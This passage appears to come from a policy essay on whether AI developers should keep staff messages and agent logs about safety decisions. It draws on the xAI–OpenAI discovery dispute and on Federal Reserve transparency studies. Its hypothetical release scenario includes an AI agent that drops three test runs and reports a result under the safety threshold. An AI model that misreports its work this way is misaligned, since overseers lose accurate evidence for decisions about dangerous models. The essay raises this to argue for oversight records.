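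The brief also quotes a 2022 ruling from Musk's litigation with Twitter. A Delaware court concluded that people whose messages Musk had to produce had probably let Signal delete relevant ones automatically. The finding is better evidence than the rest in that it comes from a judge, but it concerns a different case, from before xAI existed.

### xAI's response and the court's orders

xAI's answers before the motion are known only from OpenAI's description, because xAI marked them confidential. OpenAI had asked it to admit that its executives and employees, including Musk, had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant. On December 31, 2025, it answered that it was not currently aware of any such messages and denied the claim on that basis. OpenAI replied that nobody could be aware of messages that had deleted themselves.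 That is a fair objection to the answer, though an inadequate denial doesn't prove that xAI destroyed anything.

OpenAI asked the court to treat the point as admitted, order xAI's executives to stop using disappearing messages for business, and appoint a neutral expert to investigate. It left the question of harsher sanctions under Rule 37(e) for later.

As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have published a ruling on this motion, and xAI's written opposition does not seem to have been reported. Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, which lists news about the case up to May 2026, includes no ruling. It does include X's April complaint that OpenAI had itself "persistently evaded" document requests.

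The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas did rule on a later, narrower request. In its *Order* (2026), dated May 13, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray required X and xAI to search Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX and produce anything relevant by June 3. He reasoned that when an executive uses another account for a company's business, the company controls that account. He set the same deadline for Musk's texts and XChat messages, which the companies said they were still working on. He made no finding that anyone had destroyed messages.

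In the New York Times case, which SDNY Blog reported, OpenAI had denied controlling its employees' messages on X. It argued for a broad view of control against xAI and won. The positions aren't strictly contradictory, because the employees' accounts were personal and Musk's were business accounts. Both rulings make it harder for an AI developer to keep work messages out of a lawsuit by putting them in somebody else's system.

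X and xAI objected to the May order. OpenAI answered that the two companies had so far produced 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and no Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). These counts are consistent with messages having disappeared, but also with the companies being slow to produce them.

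In early June District Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes his main reason, that xAI's chief financial officer had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address. This may conflict with OpenAI's February filing, because the former finance chief had sworn that he communicated with Musk about business "exclusively" on Signal and XChat. The quoted passage doesn't name the sender, who may have been a different finance chief. If it was the same man, his declaration was wrong on an important point. Either way, at least some of xAI's business with Musk went through email, which normally leaves a record.

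X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026, but the case against OpenAI continued (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The court may therefore still have to decide what happened to the messages.

### How little is public

OpenAI's filing concerns ordinary business messages. The witness, a finance officer with no obvious role in testing models, listed xAI's strategy, finances and operations among his subjects, along with Grok's performance against competing products. If disappearing messages were the default throughout xAI, staff may well have discussed safety in them too. But the filing contains no evidence of a deleted message about a dangerous test result or a decision to release a model.

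Even less is known about the other developers. Google's 24-hour chats and OpenAI employees' work messages on X became public only through lawsuits about other matters. Developers commonly publish how long they keep customers' prompts, but those policies don't cover staff chats. The published requirements for frameworks in California and New York don't include a developer's own message settings, so a company can comply fully without disclosing how long it keeps its safety team's chats.

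This makes it hard to tell whether xAI was unusual. Its former finance chief believed that its retention practices were "far outside the norm" for a company of its size, and that its staff used email less than staff at any other company in his 25-year career. But he was comparing xAI with his previous employers and had not yet joined OpenAI, so his account doesn't show how xAI compared with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

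## Whether AI developers should have to keep their safety deliberations

Safety deliberations are the messages, drafts and meetings in which a developer's staff decide how to handle a risk, as distinct from the report they finish afterwards. No American law expressly requires developers to keep them, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit only to keeping track of key decisions. The argument for requiring more is that the messages contain information the reports leave out.

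### What finished reports leave out

The best figures on how far a group's discussion differs from its official result come from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) coded 5,570 recommendations that members voiced at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Of these, 22% differed from the committee's final decision, but members dissented in only 7% of formal votes. Members without a vote also speak, so the two rates don't cover quite the same people. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), which used a language model to compare the committee's transcripts with its short public statements, also reports more dissent in the transcripts.

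A developer's transparency report is more like a public statement than a transcript of the deliberations behind it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a release date. A reader who has only the report can't rule out that the company hid a serious doubt, though this doesn't prove that any particular company did.

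Disagreement that never reaches a vote can be informative. Ortiz and Rodrigo's *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) scored the Federal Open Market Committee's published minutes for hidden disagreement and tested whether the scores improved forecasts of economic growth from late 2008 to early 2026. Adding the scores to a model that already used 123 public data series cut the forecasting loss by 4.1%. The committee's own growth projections and its stated view of the risks didn't improve the forecasts.

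Surprisingly, disagreement measured from the full transcripts didn't help predict growth either, though the transcripts covered only 41 of the 70 forecasts. The minutes summarize the range of views without naming who held them, so this is some evidence that a good summary can be more useful than a verbatim archive. It is only weak evidence about AI, because predicting growth slightly better is very different from making a decision about a dangerous model.

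Auditors also need records from the time of the decision, because staff they interview months later will already know how the release turned out. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors take the company's word for most things. At the next, they examine release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, which they can do only if the company made and kept them.

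The preservation duty usually begins too late to fill this gap.

### Who has proposed it

Early proposals concentrated on reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give governments their safety-test results, details of incidents and near misses, and cases where internal review procedures had failed. Developers would also share some of this information with each other and with outside experts. A company could share all of it and still delete the conversations behind it.

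Brundage and colleagues come closest to asking for the conversations themselves. Their list of what an auditor might see includes approval emails, escalation threads and decision logs, as well as emails, message threads and call summaries about safety-relevant events. At their third level, auditors would have "continuous access to relevant internal communications related to safety and security". They estimate that this level could cost several million dollars a year and might become feasible in early 2027 if companies invested soon. For now they recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, which includes decision records but not continuous access to messages, as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

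The proposal is about access and doesn't appear to set how long a company must keep its messages. Auditors would assume the worst when a company refuses access without good reason, but a company can't refuse access to chats that have already disappeared.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, comes closer to a retention rule. Its 2026 *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require the largest developers to file quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. They would also have to keep internal records for the government to draw on, or pay a penalty. The blueprint doesn't mention staff messages or say how many years records must be kept. ARI also argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that independent parties should audit developers' general safety practices, because each of the three leading developers had walked back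 or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

No published proposal for AI developers appears to go as far as the financial recordkeeping rules. Extending those rules to AI developers could still be right, but its supporters have to show that the two industries are comparable.

### How far the comparison with finance goes

The comparison between AI developers and financial firms is strongest on who the rule would cover. Brokers and advisers have to register, so it is clear which firms must keep records. State AI laws identify large frontier developers with similar clarity, using thresholds for computing power and revenue.

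Deciding what the rule should cover is harder. Safety work at an AI developer is mixed up with ordinary engineering, and a message saying that a model "is too good at chemistry" might be a warning or a boast. An undefined term like "safety-related communications" would probably cause as much trouble as "business as such" has caused brokers. It would be better to list the subjects covered, as the adviser rule does. A list for AI could include tests for the severe risks identified in the developer's framework, decisions to release a model or use it internally, changes to its safeguards, and incidents.

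The largest difference between financial firms and AI developers is that financial firms have an examiner. SEC staff can demand a broker's records, but no American official has a similar standing right to read an AI developer's messages. Illinois's auditors and the EU's AI Office have narrower powers than the SEC.

A retention rule would achieve little unless someone outside the company could read the records. The SEC found the banks' missing texts because it could ask for messages from employees' phones. If nobody could ask an AI developer for its messages, the developer could ignore the rule for years without anyone noticing. If it obeyed, nobody would read the archive until an accident or a lawsuit. The archive might then be useful for explaining what went wrong, but it wouldn't have changed the developer's decision. A manager has more reason to take a tester's warning seriously if an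 outsider may read it next month.

ARI proposes a standing team of government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. A retention rule would make much more sense with such a team in place, because the examiners could compare a developer's messages with its published framework while there was still time to act. A rule adopted before there were any examiners would impose the burdens of an archive with few of the benefits.

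Financial regulators also have a better idea of the harm they are looking for. Traders who fix a price in a chat room commit the offence by typing, and decades of fraud cases tell investigators which messages tend to matter. A message about a dangerous test result is only evidence of what people knew, and there is little history of catastrophic AI accidents to show which messages would have given warning. This makes it harder to write a good list of subjects. But it is also a reason to collect records of near misses, since regulators would otherwise have to wait for disasters to learn from. (The SEC's own evidence that missing texts had harmed investors was thin, so the contrast isn't as sharp as it might be.)

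Setting a retention period is the easiest of these problems to solve. A fixed period like those in finance could end while a model was still in use, years after the debate over its release. Illinois's formula for audit reports, the time the model is deployed plus five years, seems a much better fit.

### Candor at the Federal Reserve

The most serious objection to a retention requirement is that people will stop saying what they think if they know their words are being kept. An accident at the Federal Reserve produced unusually good evidence about this. Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later extended the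 policy to new ones.

Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, had warned Congress that the committee "could not function effectively" if members had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public. Meade and Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They coded what each member said about Greenspan's interest-rate proposals between 1989 and 1997, and found that members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993. Dissent in formal votes, which had always been public, did not change. This makes it more likely that the prospect of publication caused the drop, since members who had simply come to agree more should have dissented less in votes too.

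Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, measured the conversation itself. They followed the 19 members in office at the time of the change, using meetings from four years on either side. In the part of the meeting where members discussed what to do about interest rates, the average member changed as follows:

| Measure | Change after November 1993 |
|---|---|
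| Words spoken | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% |

Members had moved from conversation toward prepared speeches. Hansen and colleagues then compared newcomers with veterans, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Newcomers cut back their questions more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed did, with the difference equal to about half the earlier average, and became slightly less likely to dissent. But they also brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, and their colleagues increasingly took up the topics they raised. The three economists concluded that the gain from better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss from conformity.

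These numbers may exaggerate the fall in statements and questions, because Fed staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. The economy was also changing. Comparing newcomers with veterans controls for anything that affected all members equally, but it can't rule out that members moved some arguments into private talks before the meeting. The fall in dissent is also less certain than it first appears, because Hansen and colleagues' own measure, which estimates dissent from the topics members discussed, shows no significant average change.

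Iaryczower and colleagues looked at whether the committee's advice got worse. They estimate that disagreement fell by about ten percentage points for the average Washington governor, from 29%, and by about four points for the average regional bank president. They also used a model to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Publication made the right recommendation more likely overall, mainly because members suppressed their personal biases to look competent, although secrecy did better in booms. That finding depends heavily on the model, since nobody can directly observe what the right interest rate was.

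Ortiz and Rodrigo found that the disagreement recorded in the minutes halved after 1993, but they detected no change in what it indicated about future growth. The remaining dissent was apparently as useful as before.

FOMC members already knew they were being taped, but in 1993 they learned that the public would read their words, with their names attached. A rule that let a few examiners read AI developers' messages in confidence would probably inhibit people less. But an engineer's message could turn up within months in a lawsuit over someone's death, whereas Fed officials faced embarrassment five years later. Engineers can also switch to Signal far more easily than the FOMC can hold a secret meeting.

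A broad retention rule would therefore most likely lead people to write down fewer offhand doubts and more prepared ones. Losing the offhand doubts would matter, because a vague worry in a chat may be the first sign of a problem. But the Fed's experience suggests that people would still give useful answers under a rule that had them write down considered objections with their evidence.

### Calls, volume, secrets and lawsuits

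A broad rule would probably also push sensitive talk onto the phone, and no archive of messages can prevent that. But staff can't easily run an entire release by phone, because they need to share test results, code and approvals. A rule requiring a written record of the decision is harder to avoid by phone, since it applies however people reached the decision. The record still won't include a manager's threat on a call unless the person threatened reports it.

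A large volume of messages is manageable to store but much harder to read. If 400 staff each send 100 messages a day, they produce 40,000 a day, less than half the 96,000 at the smallest adviser in SIFMA's survey. Over 250 days, that comes to 10 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 people working full-time for a year.

Software can screen the messages first, but rare messages are hard to find even with a good filter. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million matter, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 useful messages and about 100,000 irrelevant ones. An examiner would do better to start from a particular decision and read the messages sent around that time. Thirty people send only 30,000 messages in the ten working days before a release, and the same filter would cut those to a few hundred.

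Security is a better argument against keeping everything. Testers discuss which instructions got past a model's safeguards and what dangerous help the model then gave, and a searchable archive of those discussions would be very useful to a thief. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, who suggest that auditors work on company premises or on secured devices, that different auditors see different material, and that AI systems summarize whatever is too sensitive to share. These measures protect the material during an audit but don't remove the risk of storing it for years, so a rule should let companies keep the dangerous details outside the general archive, under tighter security.

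Companies will also worry that plaintiffs would obtain the messages, as they would if the messages were relevant to a lawsuit and not privileged. That would help a person injured by a model, who may have no other way to prove what the company knew. A careful company may also want the messages to defend itself. But Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. A duty to keep every internal message expressing doubt could have a similar effect.

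One proposal is to create safe harbors that would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. A blanket immunity would go too far, because a company could then report a danger, release the model anyway and avoid responsibility. Under ARI's narrower approach, the government would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but compliance would not protect the developer from other lawsuits. That seems about right for a regulator, though it does little to reassure a company worried about jury verdicts. Any rule would also have to respect legal privilege and leave room for confidential safety-reporting schemes, which depend on people trusting that their names won't be revealed.

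### One release, ten messages

Suppose a developer is deciding in March whether to release a model. Under its safety framework, a model that completes more than five of 20 dangerous test tasks needs extra safeguards before release. The developer deletes chat messages and AI agent logs after 30 days and keeps email for two years. A manager's Signal messages disappear after one day. The developer releases the model without the extra safeguards, and in November someone uses it to cause serious harm.

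The table compares three possible rules. The broadest requires the company to keep all communications between staff. Another requires a decision record, written at the time, that states the decision, the evidence, any dissents and who approved it. The narrowest requires the company to stop deleting records only after an incident.

| Message | Keep all communications | Decision record with dissents | Keep everything after an incident |
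|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, in chat: the model completed seven tasks, so it is over the limit | Kept | Included as a dissent | Lost |
| Colleague, in chat: a hint in the instructions may have helped it | Kept | Included as evidence | Lost |
| Tester and an AI agent: the agent reruns the test without the hint, reports four successes and mentions that it dropped three runs | Lost, because only one party is a person | Result included; dropped runs only if the record must list them | Lost |
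| Manager to tester, on Signal: call it inconclusive, we can't move the date | Lost, in breach of the rule | Included only if the tester reports it | Lost |
| Engineer, by email: the safety filter misses 2% of harmful requests | Kept | Included as evidence | Kept |
| Lawyer, by email: whether the result must go to a regulator | Kept, but privileged | A note that the company took legal advice | Kept, but privileged |
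| Tester, in chat: the exact wording that got past the safeguards | Kept, with a security risk | Left out | Lost |
| Product lead, in chat: can we discuss this by phone? | Kept, without the call | Left out | Lost |
| Colleague, in chat: a lunch order | Kept | Left out | Lost |
| Head of safety, by email: release approved | Kept | Included | Kept |

The narrowest rule would require the company to keep only the three emails. They show an engineer measuring the filter, a lawyer considering the company's duties and the head of safety approving the release. An investigator would see an orderly process and might never learn that a tester had objected. If nobody had been harmed, the rule would not have required the company to keep anything, so the company could repeat the same mistake with its next model.

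Keeping all communications saves eight of the ten, including the lunch order and the instructions for defeating the safeguards. The manager's Signal message is missing, as many of the bankers' texts were, and an examiner would probably find it only by checking phones. The exchange with the AI agent is also missing. It may have decided the result, since the three dropped runs could have brought the total back to seven.

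The decision record is a page or two long and contains most of what an investigator would need, but its reliability depends on who writes it. A manager might write that the first result was inconclusive and a second test came in under the limit. Several requirements would make a slanted account harder to write. The tester should write the dissent personally, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards. The record should list any results that staff or software discarded. Everyone who worked on the tests should have to add an objection or sign that they have none, and the company should lock the record before the release.

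These requirements wouldn't protect a tester who is afraid of the manager. Letting an examiner or auditor speak to the tester privately would help, as would the whistleblower protections that some of these laws already contain.

A recorded dissent could also stop the deletion of related messages. In this example, the tester's objection in March would have saved the chat and the agent's log before their timers ran out, though probably not the Signal message. The company would keep a detailed archive for the few contested decisions and could go on deleting the rest. But managers would have another reason to discourage dissent. Combining a decision record with this kind of hold still looks better than any of the three rules alone, because it keeps far less than the financial rules require and relies less on luck than waiting for an incident.

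### Exchanges with AI agents

An engineer's instruction to a piece of software probably would not count as a communication under a rule like the one for brokers. A rule for AI developers that covered only messages between people would miss much of the work.

When a tester asks a colleague to repeat an experiment, the colleague may reply that the setup looks wrong, and their messages record the doubt. If the tester asks an AI agent instead, the doubt may appear only in the tester's instructions. The agent may choose which runs to count, write the summary and pass it to another agent that drafts the risk report. A person might read only the final draft. An archive of staff messages would contain the approval of the report but not the choices that led to it.

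ARI argues that human oversight of AI research shrinks as developers automate more of it. The quarterly filings it proposes would therefore include the share of a developer's computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined. An examiner could check those percentages only against logs of what the AI agents did and who reviewed their work. Prosecutors may want the same logs under the Justice Department's December 2026 memo.

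Keeping everything would be even less practical for agents than for people. If each of the 400 staff ran five agents, and each agent logged 2,000 steps a day, a year of 250 working days would produce a billion entries, 100 times the number of human messages. A sensible rule would cover agents' work that contributes to a safety decision. The developer would keep the instructions, the agent's actions, all the results including discarded ones, and the name of whoever accepted them. It could delete the rest of the log sooner.

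The objection about candor is weaker for agents because they have no careers to protect, although engineers might word their instructions more carefully if they expected an auditor to read them. Agents' logs often exist already, because engineers need them to find out why something failed. Developers would mainly have to decide early enough which logs are important and store those securely.
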